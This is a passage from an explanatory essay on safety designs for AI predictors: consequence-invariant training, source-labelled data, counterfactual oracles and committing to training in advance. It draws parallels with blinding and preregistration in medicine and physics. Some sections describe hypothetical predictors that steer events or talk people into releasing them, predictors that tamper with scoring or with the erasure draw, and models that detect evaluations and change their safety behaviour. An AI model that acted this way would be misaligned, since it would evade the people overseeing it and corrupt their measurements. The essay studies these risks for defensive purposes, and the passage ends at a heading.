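The condition uses relabellings of possible futures. A possible world here is a complete history, past and future. A permitted relabelling swaps worlds only with others that have the same past, and it must leave the prior probability of every set of worlds unchanged. The predictor's released answers count as part of the future, so a relabelling can change them too.

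Suppose someone will toss a fair coin next year and nothing else depends on the result. Swapping heads and tails is then a permitted relabelling. If the prior gives rain 5% and sunshine 95%, swapping those two is not permitted because it would change their probabilities. Most swaps of a "yes" for a "no" are also ruled out, because they would change the probabilities of everything connected with the event.

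Let Q be a predictor, and let σQ be the predictor that answers every question as Q would answer the relabelled question. If Q gives heads 60%, σQ gives tails 60%. An objective J is consequence-invariant if it always gives the two the same score:

J(Q) = J(σQ)

A training process is consequence-invariant if each of its steps is as likely after relabelling as before:

P(σQ at step t | σQ at step t − 1) = P(Q at step t | Q at step t − 1)

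If training has a 10% chance of turning a predictor's slight lean towards heads into a heavy one, it must have the same chance of turning a slight lean towards tails into a heavy one.

To see why this catches a hidden reward, take two predictors that fit the data equally well. Releasing the first makes event A more likely, and releasing the second makes event B more likely. Suppose a permitted relabelling swaps A with B, and so turns each predictor into the other. An objective that rewarded A would give the first predictor a better score. But an invariant objective must give both predictors the same score, so it cannot reward one event over the other. Bengio and colleagues give a more general version of this argument, but leave open exactly how the informal rule relates to the formal condition.

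They also prove that the exact Bayesian posterior has the symmetry. A useless predictor that answers 50% to everything has it too, so the condition tests for neutrality, not accuracy. A real network will almost certainly lack the symmetry when training begins, because its random errors are lopsided, and may lack it for a long time afterwards. The requirement therefore applies to the objective and the training process, not to the predictor at each moment.

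The symmetry removes any pressure in a particular direction, but the finished predictor may still have one. An even-handed process can produce a predictor that steers towards heads, as long as it was equally likely to produce one that steers towards tails. To address this, Bengio and colleagues rely on a separate argument that dangerous predictors are rare.

### A random walk

Their worked example shows what the symmetry would rule out if the finished predictor had it. A number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. Before each step, the predictor announces the chance of a move up, and the announcement affects the real chance. If the predictor announces a chance between 25% and 75%, that becomes the real chance. If it announces less than 25%, the real chance is 25%, and if it announces more than 75%, the real chance is 75%.

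Every forecast from 25% to 75% is therefore a fixed point. The predictor can move its forecast up or down within that range without making a false report, so requiring accuracy does not restrain it.

The relevant relabelling is a mirror. It swaps up with down, and each position with the one at the same distance on the other side of zero. In the example the prior treats both sides alike. A predictor with the symmetry must then satisfy

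Q(up, at position z) = 1 − Q(up, at position −z)

If the announced probability is 70% at +2, it must be 30% at −2, and it must be 50% at zero because zero is its own mirror image.

The table applies this to four predictors, three of which steer as strongly as possible towards some target. The middle columns give the chance of a move up that each predictor announces at five positions.

| Target | −4 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +4 | Has the symmetry? |
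|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| +3 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% | No |
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 25% | Yes |
| The nearer of −3 and +3 | 75% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 25% | Yes |

The predictor that aims for +3 violates the symmetry between −3 and +3. Its announcements at −1 and +1 add up to 150% instead of 100%, and at zero it announces 75% instead of 50%. The symmetry allows a predictor to pull towards +3 from nearby points only if it pulls equally hard towards −3 from the matching points on the other side of zero.

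A strong pull towards zero satisfies the symmetry condition. With this pull, a number that starts at zero has about a 67% chance of being at zero after 100 steps, compared with about 8% without any steering. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry does not protect against targets that the relabelling leaves unchanged, such as zero.

More symmetries give more protection. In a second version of the example, the positions form a ring, and a random shift after the predictor's release determines where the number starts. No position is then special, so the condition rules out steering towards any of them. In general, the protection depends on how many equally likely counterparts an outcome has, and on whether the predictor's questions can express them. The paper calls this caveat critical but does not analyse it.

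Many harmful outcomes may be closer to the zero in this example than to +3. A bank run and a calm week have different prior probabilities, so swapping them is not a permitted relabelling. Any protection would have to come from subtler swaps, such as exchanging a run for an equally improbable event, and it is unclear how often those would be available.

The result also depends on the prior. The random-walk example assumes that every possible set of announcements is equally likely before training. If the prior had been certain of one set, a predictor that made those announcements would have passed, even if they all pushed the number upwards. Whoever writes the prior therefore partly determines what counts as neutral.

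### Recording who said what

Consequence-invariant training does not by itself stop a predictor from picking up the aims of the people who wrote its training data. LawZero addresses this with *contextualization*, which converts the data so that "X" becomes "source S said X". This is the part of the design closest to conflict-of-interest disclosure.

Every record must be either a *factual observation* or a *communication act*. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation that someone has run, or a proven statement. Anything else is a communication act, which records that a named source said something, and where and when. If the kind is unclear, the conversion should treat the item as a communication act. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that declares its product safe. The dataset would record that the company made this statement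 on a certain date, and the predictor would have to infer separately whether the product is safe.

Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Flat Earth Society, which claims in its FAQ that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². It is true that the society published this, and a predictor can learn from that fact without accepting the physics. The predictor treats the claim itself as a hypothesis, which should end up with a negligible probability because it conflicts with nearly everything else in the data. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine the Internet flooded with copies of the claim that the Earth is flat. Each copy would move an ordinary language model further towards the claim, whereas a model trained on contextualized data would mainly learn more about the people who make it.

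A label alone does not produce this result, so the design includes a component called the Explainer to make the predictor consider whether a claim is true. The Explainer proposes explanations for each record. When the record is that someone asserted X, the explanations must include "X is true". The designers expect true explanations to do better than false ones because a single fact can account for many people's statements, measurements and mistakes, but they describe this as an assumption that needs testing.

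The predictor would have to treat a company's declaration that its product is safe as weaker evidence than an independent laboratory's approval. Suppose half of all new products are safe, and companies declare 95% of the safe ones and 80% of the unsafe ones to be safe. Out of 200 products, they make 95 true declarations and 80 false ones, so a declaration raises the probability of safety only from 50% to about 54%. If an independent laboratory approves 90% of safe products and 20% of unsafe ones, its approval raises the probability to about 82%.

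Suppose the company repeats its claim ten times. If all ten statements come from one marketing decision, the probability should stay at 54%. A predictor that treated them as ten independent pieces of evidence would give 85%, even though every record listed the correct source. So the predictor needs to learn what each source would have said whether or not it was true, and which sources represent the same interest.

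Labels can also be wrong. If hired writers drafted the article on Study 329, which its named authors deny, a record naming only those authors would omit the most important source. A claim can also be mislabeled as a measurement. If a conversion program labeled the company's list of side effects from that trial as direct measurements, the company's choice of terms would enter the dataset as fact.

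### Can a predictor learn to discount interested sources?

The people in the coin-jar experiment discounted too little, and the results for language models are uneven. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on recommendations from speakers who differed in how much they stood to gain and how close they were to the listener. It compared the models' judgements with people's and with those of a mathematical model of a rational listener who allows for the speaker's motives. In these tidy scenarios, models that answered without extended reasoning did well: their judgements had correlations above 0.9 with people's and above 0.78 with the rational listener's. Reasoning models were less reliable, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.72 with the rational listener's judgements.

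The models did much worse on real advertising. When they judged products from 300 sponsored segments in YouTube videos, the correlation between their judgments and the rational listener's fell below 0.2. A prompt that drew attention to the speaker's intentions and incentives raised the correlation substantially, so the models had some of the necessary ability but often didn't use it. These results are from 2025 and some of the models were released in 2024, so current models may do better.

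Part of the difficulty may come from the way developers prepare training data. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy for language models, notes that models learn from text with no information about its origin, so they can tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. More training does not reliably fix this. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) used surprising facts, such as Mercury's day being longer than its year, to test whether models follow what is true or what merely sounds true. Models moved back and forth between the two during training instead of steadily improving.

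*JT-Safe* (2025) describes adding source details such as author, time and place to training text, partly so that a model can adjust its confidence according to the source. This changes the training data less than contextualization does, because the text itself stays the same and the model still learns to continue it.

*Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) reports a more worrying result. A small language model was trained further on documents about invented events, each of which began and ended with a statement that its contents were fictional. When asked about the events afterwards, models trained this way identified them as fictional only about 9% of the time. The model had apparently learned the story but not the warning, although models readily follow such a warning when it appears in a prompt.

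Penman got the figure up to about 91% with an additional network that alters the training adjustments themselves, so a model can learn to treat a text as fiction. Unlike the models in these tests, the Scientist AI would not start as an ordinary language model, and it would be trained to estimate the probability that a claim is true instead of predicting the next word. This may be enough to make it use the labels, but the experiment is a good reason not to assume that a predictor will use a label just because it is there.

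### How workable this is

The informal rule is workable now. An inspector with access to the code and records could check what the objective measures, how the network changes, and why the developers chose one checkpoint over another. No journal can check a scientist's motives so directly. But under the rule, developers can't pick a forecaster by seeing how its published forecasts turn out, which is the most natural way to find a good one. They also give up the trial-and-error training that teaches today's models to act as agents. Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor could in principle retain everything a language model learns from predicting the next word, but they have not tested this.

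The formal condition is more useful as a design target than as a test. Its proponents concede that it is difficult to certify from a system's behaviour, since an inspector would first have to find a relabelling that affects the events in question. They say they may eventually want a weaker version. They also think someone could write an objective that has the symmetry by definition, which would make testing unnecessary, but they have not yet produced one.

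Contextualization is the least developed part. The paper lists what the conversion must achieve but gives no finished algorithm. A program would have to convert an enormous amount of text, nearly all of it without human checking, and Bengio and colleagues accept that an attacker might target the program itself. Researchers can at least test soon whether the labels work. They could train small predictors on the same text with and without source records, add thousands of copies of an interested party's false claim, and see how far each predictor's estimate moves. As a cheaper starting point, Bengio and colleagues suggest retraining an existing language model with their objective and contextualized data.

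## Blinding, and predictors that answer as if nobody will read them

Blinding can keep a stake from influencing a result even when nobody can remove the stake. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes applying this idea to a predictor by scoring it only when nobody reads its answer, so an answer meant to influence readers would not improve its score.

### Who is blind

The term "double-blind" has no fixed meaning, so it does not establish who in a trial was blind. Patients who know they are getting the new treatment may feel better because they expect to, and patients who know they are not may drop out or look for help elsewhere. According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, patients who know their treatment exaggerate its benefit by an average of 0.56 standard deviations, which would count as a medium-sized effect for a real treatment.

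Outcome assessors, who rate how patients are doing, can be blinded even when patients can't. For example, patients know whether they have had an operation, but a stranger reading their X-rays doesn't have to know. Analysts, who decide which patients to exclude and which statistical model to fit, can also be blinded.

Blinding assessors only helps if they do the measuring. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* covers 52 trials, 44 of which reported blind assessors. But 26 of the 52 relied on questionnaires that patients filled in themselves, and patients usually know whether they have had therapy.

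### Do blind assessors report different results?

In the most direct test, two people assess the same patients, but only one knows which treatment each patient received. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) pooled 21 such trials, with 4,391 patients. Most outcomes called for judgement, such as how well a patient was functioning. Assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated its effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% on average (95% confidence interval 4% to 57%). Suppose half of the untreated patients do badly, and blind assessors find that 44% of the treated ones do. Assessors who know the treatment would then typically report about 34% for the treated patients.

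The two sets of assessors still agreed about most patients. Misjudging a median of 3% of the patients in a trial was enough to produce the bias, so an assessor could judge almost every patient fairly and still distort the result.

Other studies of this design had similar results. Hróbjartsson's *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* found that knowing the treatment inflated the effect on rating scales by 68%, with a very wide interval of 14% to 230%. For the time until an event, such as a relapse, *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (2014) found an exaggeration of 27%, although the bias ran the other way in a few unusual trials. A later analysis of 43 trials found an average exaggeration of 29%, rising to 43% where industry paid for the trial. We would expect this difference if blinding matters most where the stake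 is largest, though industry trials differ from others in many ways.

*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) found no such effect. The study, known as MetaBLIND, compared whole trials that had blinding with similar trials that did not, using 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses (statistical summaries of trials on the same question). For outcomes that depend on an assessor's judgement, the ratio of the odds ratio in unblinded trials to that in blinded trials was 1.01, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.18. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a lower one means that unblinded trials exaggerate the treatment effect. The most subjective outcomes showed no more bias than the least subjective ones.

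Other differences between trials with and without blinding are the obvious explanation for this result, but probably not the right one. In MetaBLIND, trials with blind assessors had three times the odds of properly concealing which group the next patient would join. Careless trials tend to exaggerate benefits for several reasons at once, so this difference should have made the lack of blinding look worse than it is, as Moustgaard and colleagues point out.

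Two other explanations seem more likely. One is that some trials were in the wrong category. MetaBLIND usually had to accept a report's description of a trial as double-blind, and it counted trials with unclear blinding as unblinded. Such mistakes, and blinds that failed during the trial, would make any real difference look smaller. The other is that researchers probably use two sets of assessors because they expect bias. In the later pooling, 30 of the 43 trials had highly subjective outcomes. The average trial may therefore have less observer bias than the trials with two sets of assessors suggest, and MetaBLIND's interval is compatible with an exaggeration of up to 14%.

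*The impact of blinding on trial results*, a review of both kinds of evidence, reports moderate confidence in the comparisons within trials for yes-or-no outcomes and low confidence in those between trials. Overall, it seems likely that assessors who hope for a particular result lean towards it when they have room for judgement. Who is blinded also matters. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found that estimates of side effects were about a third lower when the patients or the staff treating them knew the treatment, but were no different when the assessors were unblinded. This makes sense because assessors can only count the side effects that patients mention and doctors ask about.

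### Blind analysis in physics

Physicists often have no patients or assessors to blind, so they hide the answer from themselves. The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab measured how fast a muon's spin turns in a magnetic field. Two people outside the team set the experiment's clock slightly off its nominal rate and kept the true frequency secret. Every result the team calculated was wrong by an unknown amount, so nobody on the team could tell whether a correction moved it towards the value they hoped for. The team opened the envelopes holding the frequency in February 2021, after settling the analysis.

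The evidence for blinding comes more from history than from controlled comparisons. Robert Millikan's early value for the electron's charge was slightly too low, and later published values rose gradually towards the right one. Richard Feynman attributed this gradual rise to physicists looking harder for mistakes when their results were far from Millikan's.

A secret offset works because the physicists can do their job without knowing the final number. Finding something to hide from a predictor is harder. To forecast a bank run, it needs information about the bank, its depositors and how they react to news, and it would need the same information to cause one.

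### When people guess their group

A blind can fail without anyone breaking the rules. A drug may have recognisable side effects, or a patient may say something revealing. Researchers can check for this by asking people to guess each patient's treatment. *Study Protocol*, the plan for a trial of a capsule for slipped discs, has assessors do this at the end and compares their success rate with the 50% expected by chance. With 100 patients, 65 correct guesses would almost certainly mean that information had leaked.

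The Bang index, a common measure of blinding, runs from −1 (every guess wrong) through 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (every guess right). In *Is blinding in studies of manual soft tissue mobilisation of the back*, a small trial of massage-like treatment, assessors scored 0.09 for patients who had the real treatment and −0.10 for the others, so the blinding seems to have worked.

A high score is harder to interpret. If a drug works very well, assessors can guess who took it by seeing who got better, even if nothing leaked beforehand. A guess made early in the trial is more informative, because the drug has had less time to work.

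### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume, as a worst case, that their predictor may be arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it from their control. They call their main design a *counterfactual oracle*.

1. The developers ask about something that an automatic system can measure later, such as whether a bank fails this year.
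2. The predictor gives its answer.
3. A random draw decides what happens to the answer. With a small probability, say 1%, there is an *erasure*, and no person ever sees it.
4. After an erasure, the automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer. If there is no erasure, the predictor gets zero and the developers switch it off, and only then does anyone read the answer.

Let F be the quantity in question, o the answer and S a proper scoring rule. The indicator I is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if not. The reward is

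R = I × S(F, o)

If E stands for an erasure, the expected reward is

P(E) × (expected value of S(F, o), given E)

The predictor cannot change P(E), the probability of an erasure. It can only improve the second factor, which covers the occasions when nobody reads the answer. The forecast cannot affect the outcome on those occasions, so the best answer is the honest one, which is the probability of the event in a world where nobody sees the forecast.

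In the newspaper example, suppose the chance of a run on the bank is 20% if nobody reads the forecast. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty when the answer is erased is 0.16 for an answer of 20% and 0.75 for 97%. An answer of 97% would cause a panic only if people read it, and then the score is zero whether or not the bank fails. An answer that talked somebody into releasing the predictor would also score zero, because somebody would have to read it.

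The argument fails if the predictor can tamper with the automatic scoring, as Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge. It also fails if the predictor can influence the draw. If scores are penalties, for instance, the predictor does better when there is no erasure, so it has an incentive to influence the draw.

They tested the design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the forecast, each company made a fixed profit. If people did see it, the company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of whatever the network had forecast. A company that would have made 6 with no published forecast therefore made 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The only published forecast that would have come true for that company was 10.5. The network's error fell to zero when its forecasts were erased before anyone saw them, but not when they were published, because it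 had learned to predict the profits companies would make if nobody saw its forecasts.

The design also limits what people can ask. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody will still test the treatment after an erasure. People also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle could predict this and would then describe a world in which people act on the second one's answer.

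### Narrower channels and imagined erasures

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, lets people read every answer but restricts the predictor to a short list of answers that the developers consider safe, at the extreme only yes or no. Even a very intelligent system should have difficulty talking anyone into anything with a single word.

A predictor limited to a short list of answers can still make its own answer come true. Suppose the newspaper's AI may say only "run" or "no run", and readers treat these as forecasts of 100% and 0%. "Run" would then be right 94.6% of the time and "no run" 91.9%, so a predictor rewarded for being right would say "run". Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend the design for questions where publishing the answer does not change which answer is best. They also warn against splitting one long answer between two oracles when nobody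 can check the halves separately, because two harmless halves might form a dangerous message.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a version of the oracle that doesn't throw away real answers. This oracle has two models of the world. One is learned from observation and describes the world as it is. The other is the same, except that people always see a blank screen. The oracle picks the answer that best fits events in the blank-screen world, then displays it in the real one.

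This avoids erasures but also loses the data they provide. In Holtman's version, real people never face a blank screen, so the oracle has no examples of how they behave when they do. Holtman suggests learning from times when people asked about something else and the answer told them nothing about the present question. That might work for the weather in another city, but people who haven't thought to ask about a bank may behave differently from people who asked and got no reply.

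### What an unread forecast leaves out

All erasure designs predict what would happen if nobody read the prediction, a condition that fails once somebody reads it. In the bank example, publishing a forecast of 20% reassures depositors and lowers the real chance of a run to about 15.8%. Among forecasts between 10% and 60%, the gap between the forecast and the real chance is largest at 30%, where publishing lowers the real chance to 24.6%.

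For many scientific questions, such as whether a molecule binds to a protein or a proof contains an error, the answer doesn't depend on who reads the forecast. For warnings, people may want a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. In the Covid-19 example, no published forecast can be accurate, because policymakers react to it. An erasure oracle would still predict that an outbreak is certain if nobody acts on a forecast, which is a good reason to act.

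The gap matters to people affected by what happens after publication. A depositor deciding whether to withdraw money and a regulator deciding how much emergency cash to keep ready both need the 15.8% figure.

Erasure is least useful for questions about the answer itself. The Scientist AI's guardrail has to estimate whether releasing an answer would cause harm. An answer that nobody reads causes no harm, so a predictor that always predicts as if its answer will go unread would report no added risk even from instructions for a weapon.

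### Asking what a given answer would cause

LawZero's design still asks the predictor about a world where people read its answer, but treats the released answer as imposed from outside. In the plain version given by Fornasiere and colleagues, the predictor is asked how likely event Y would be if it output q, and is told that its actual answer may well be different. Training repeats the question for many values of q.

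Bengio and colleagues write the imposed answer with do(), a notation from the mathematics of cause and effect:

P(Y | do(released answer = q))

This differs from the probability of Y given that somebody has observed the answer q. Suppose 10 of 100 banks are weak, and a newspaper prints warnings about 8 of the weak banks and 9 of the 90 sound ones. After a warning, 60% of weak banks and 20% of sound banks suffer a run. A reader who sees a warning should put the chance of a run at 39%, partly because weak banks are more likely to get warnings. If the newspaper instead warned about a bank chosen at random, the chance would be 24%. The do() probability is the second figure, which reflects only what the warning causes. A predictor that used the first would treat its own hypothetical answer as new evidence about the bank.

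For this reason, the designers require an imposed answer to change the predictor's beliefs about the future but not about the past. They also forbid any training signal from passing back through the released answer. Training therefore doesn't reward the predictor for choosing a q that makes events easier to predict, which keeps the arrangement within consequence-invariant training.

With enough of these questions, one can recover the whole curve of how readers respond. Erasure gives only one point on that curve, where the released answer is blank. The guardrail needs both, because it compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of releasing none.

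The scaffold can then look for a fixed point:

q = P(Y | do(released answer = q))

For the bank, that gives 10%, 60% and 90%, so the system needs a way to choose between them. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to explicit rules in the scaffold that people can inspect. These rules may favour the safer answer. Fornasiere and colleagues mention a rule that ignores consequences and picks the least definite prediction about the future. That would presumably be 60%, which makes a run six times as likely as the 10% answer would.

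If there is no fixed point, the scaffold can release the answer with the smallest error. In the Covid-19 example, even that answer is wrong by about 50 percentage points, so it would be better to tell policymakers what would happen if each possible forecast were released.

The weak point is answering these questions accurately, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. For any one event, people see only one released answer, so nobody finds out what the others would have caused. Bengio and colleagues suggest training on questions generated from small causal diagrams, and on simple situations set up so that a forecast affects the result. This training would teach a predictor what do() means, but it would still have to infer how frightened depositors behave.

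The Scientist AI's predictor is also blind in a more ordinary sense, because it keeps no memory from one question to the next. This makes it harder for the predictor to carry out a plan that needs several answers.

Hiding the reader's identity also has a drawback. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) considers an adviser whose advice reaches both a defender and an attacker. In one of its games, the two players each search one of two places for a treasure and split it if both find it. Advice given only to the defender would raise the defender's average share from a half to three quarters, but advice given to both players leaves it at a half. A predictor that cannot know who is asking has the same difficulty with questions that are useful to both sides, so any screening of users has to happen outside the predictor.

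### Models that see through blinds

Developers also use a kind of blinding when they test a model, hoping it will behave as it would in real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have improved a lot since then, so the figure is probably higher now.

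Recognising a test can also change what a model does. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) describes patterns of internal activity that track whether a model classifies its situation as a test. Strengthening or weakening these patterns changed the models' safety behaviour, though not always in the same direction. Bengio and colleagues cite this work, along with 2026 research suggesting that models may be able to detect when they are in training.

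The counterfactual oracle is better protected than an ordinary test. If the draw comes after the answer, the predictor cannot detect the result when it answers. But it could learn that certain kinds of question are never scored, because erasures can only produce a score for questions with a measurable outcome, and developers will be reluctant to erase answers they urgently need. Any answer to those questions would earn zero, so the reward would not correct an error or restrain a goal acquired elsewhere.

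Similarly, removing the author's name from a text doesn't blind a judge who can recognize the author's style. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reports that language models could pick out their own summaries more often than chance. When the researchers trained models to get better at this, the models' preference for their own summaries also grew.

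This is less of a problem for forecasts than for arguments. A bare "20%" has no recognisable style and can be scored against what happened, without a judge. In the Scientist AI, however, the Explainer writes reasons and the predictor assesses them, so if both favour the same style, the predictor could accept a bad argument. Developers could test for this by having the predictor assess the same argument in several wordings.

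### Which blinds a developer could use

Erasure could work today for questions that resolve quickly and in large numbers, such as traffic or sales, but it would be a very slow way to train a predictor from scratch. With a 1% erasure rate, 1,000 questions produce about ten scores, and for each score somebody goes without an answer. Historical records provide the same protection faster and without withholding answers.

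Erasures may be more valuable as an experiment. If the developers choose at random which forecasts to publish, they can compare what happened after published forecasts with what happened after withheld ones, as a drug trial compares treatment with placebo. The difference measures the forecasts' influence, and it would provide some of the real data that is missing for LawZero's do() questions.

How much data this takes depends on how strong the influence is. To detect the difference between 20% and 15.8% as reliably as clinical trials usually require, the developers would need about 1,300 banks with published forecasts and another 1,300 without. They could collect data on that many road junctions in an afternoon, but not on that many bank runs, elections or wars, so the predictor's answers to do() questions about those will have to rest mostly on its general understanding of how people react.

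## Committing in advance, from preregistration to frozen training rules

People with a stake in a result often bias it after the data have been collected, when they decide which outcome to emphasise or which patients to exclude. Blinding hides the results from whoever makes those decisions. Committing in advance means making them before anyone knows which choice will favour whom. In AI, developers would decide how to train a predictor and when to release its answers before they saw any of those answers.

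### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. None of the earlier trials had been registered in advance, whereas all of the later ones had named their main outcome beforehand on the public register ClinicalTrials.gov.

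Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, nearly half of these trials could have reported a success, not far below the earlier rate.

Registration coincided with other changes, so the comparison cannot isolate its effect. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations. The share of trials with a placebo group hardly changed, and 23 of the 25 later trials had some industry support, which should have made positive results more likely.

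The later trials also tended to measure different outcomes. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the state of an artery, which are easier to change than death rates. Only four of the later trials had a main outcome of that kind. But trials that counted events such as deaths, heart attacks and strokes show a similar drop, from 7 successes in 14 trials to 1 in 21. Registration plausibly explains part of the drop, though we can't tell how much from 55 trials.

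### Committing the journal as well as the author

With a *registered report*, a journal decides whether to publish a study by reviewing its plan, before anyone has results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers in psychology. The results supported the hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

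Researchers may prefer this format for hypotheses they doubt, so bias may not explain the whole gap. Still, 96% is hard to believe, because even if every hypothesis in those papers were true, the studies would have needed a 96% chance of detecting the effect.

Ordinary preregistration seems to do less. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related non-preregistered studies. The preregistered studies did not have a lower share of positive results or smaller effects. One possible reason is that preregistration commits only the author. Journals can still select papers with positive results, which biases the published literature even if every author kept to their plan.

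### How closely authors follow their plans

Many authors do not keep to their plans. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in 2015. They compared each of the 67 papers with the trial's protocol or, if they could not find one, its registry entry. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes without declaring them. Fifty-eight of the trials (87%) broke a reporting standard that all five journals endorse.

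The team sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. The team counted any undeclared change without judging whether it mattered, so the 87% is not the share of trials with misleading conclusions. But readers could not have judged whether the changes mattered either, because the papers did not mention them.

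Later studies found similar problems elsewhere. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (2024) examined 300 studies and found that plans often lacked detail and authors often departed from them without saying so. In *Preregistration of Psychology Meta-Analyses*, Sandoval-Lentisco et al. (2025) found that meta-analyses departed from their plans a median of eight times and that most departures went undisclosed.

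An undisclosed departure from a registered plan can be sensible and still affect the result. *Declining trends in adolescent alcohol consumption and related harms* re-examines a 2025 review of teenage drinking. After registering their plan, the reviewers decided to leave out data from 2020 onwards because of the pandemic. According to a note in their data file, this changed the direction of some results. The published review doesn't mention this. *The Uptake of Preregistration*, a study of sports science, handles a departure from its plan better. It combines two groups of journals because one had too few articles, explains why, and also gives the originally planned analysis.

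A public plan helps only if somebody compares it with what the researchers did, and few people have the time. Goldacre and colleagues needed one to seven hours to check each trial. A computer can compare two files in seconds, which is one reason to expect commitments to work better for training runs than for papers.

### Sealing a forecast

Developers could commit in advance to a predictor's forecasts, its training or its release policy. Forecasts are the easiest to commit to. The developer writes a forecast and a long random string to a file, then publishes the file's *hash*, a short string that a standard program computes from the file. Nobody can work back from the hash to the forecast. Without the random string, an outsider could hash every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matches. After the event, the developer publishes the file, and anyone can check that it hasn't changed,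 because any change would produce a different hash.

A seal of this kind prevents the makers from revising a forecast or its date. But the record can still mislead unless they must open every seal. Suppose a developer seals the forecasts of 1,024 programs that toss coins to predict ten yes-or-no events. On average, one program will get all ten right, and the developer could open only that program's seal.

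Sealing a forecast does not change the predictor, and a forecast that people read before the event can still influence the event. If the forecast stays sealed until the event is over, it has no influence, much like the erased answers of a counterfactual oracle. Developers could use such forecasts to compare predictors without rewarding any of them for influencing events, but nobody could act on the forecasts in time.

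### Fixing the training before it starts

To commit to a training process, developers have to settle the dataset, the objective, how training updates the network and how they will choose the checkpoint. In the design by Bengio and colleagues, the dataset contains only records that exist when the run begins, so the consequences of released answers cannot enter it during the run. Developers must choose the checkpoint using only measures computed from that dataset, such as the training objective. These rules would exclude even sealed forecasts, which have no consequences, until a later run.

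Fixing the prior and the dataset also fixes the Bayesian posterior, so further training can bring the predictor closer to that target but cannot change the target. Influencing which data people collect next would not benefit the predictor in the current run.

These rules are for the people who train the predictor, because they can stop a run early, change the data or start again. The predictor itself has no commitment to break, and a training program applies its objective more reliably than a researcher follows a protocol. If a lab runs the same program twenty times with different random starting points and keeps the predictor whose forecasts it likes, each run may match the registered plan exactly. The lab therefore has to state in the plan how many runs it will do and how it will choose between them.

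Even with a frozen dataset, an error in a forecast could change the predictor's beliefs about the past. The stop-gradient in the design by Bengio and colleagues is there to prevent this. Their objective has the form

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; D) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past))

Here D is the dataset, Q_past is the set of answers about the data and their causes, and Q_future is the set of answers about what will happen, including after a release. The stop-gradient, sg, makes training treat whatever is inside it as a constant.

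A small example shows the effect. Suppose the records imply a 30% chance that a bank's depositors are nervous. The chance of a run is 60% if they are and 10% if they aren't, so the right forecast is 25%. Let a be the predictor's probability that the depositors are nervous, and b its forecast of a run. A simple penalty for errors in both is

(a − 0.3)² + (b − 0.1 − 0.5a)²

If training can adjust both numbers freely, they end at 30% and 25%. But a real network has limited capacity and never quite finishes training, so its forecast might get stuck at 45%. Training then lowers the total penalty by raising a to 38%, without any new evidence about the depositors, because a forecast of 45% looks less wrong if they are more nervous. With the stop-gradient, the second term cannot change a, so a stays at 30% and the whole error remains in the forecast.

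The design also requires every future event to work by a mechanism that past events share, so that the predictor has something to learn from. For example, it would learn from old bank runs how depositors react, and would have to use the same explanation for new ones.

Bengio and colleagues consider this construction sufficient for their informal rule, but have not yet analysed whether it satisfies the formal symmetry condition. It may also fall short in practice if a single network gives both kinds of answer, because correcting the forecasts changes parameters that the answers about the past also depend on. The stop-gradient in the formula does not prevent this, so developers would need separate networks or some other way to keep the answers about the past from shifting while they train the forecasts.

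### The next training run

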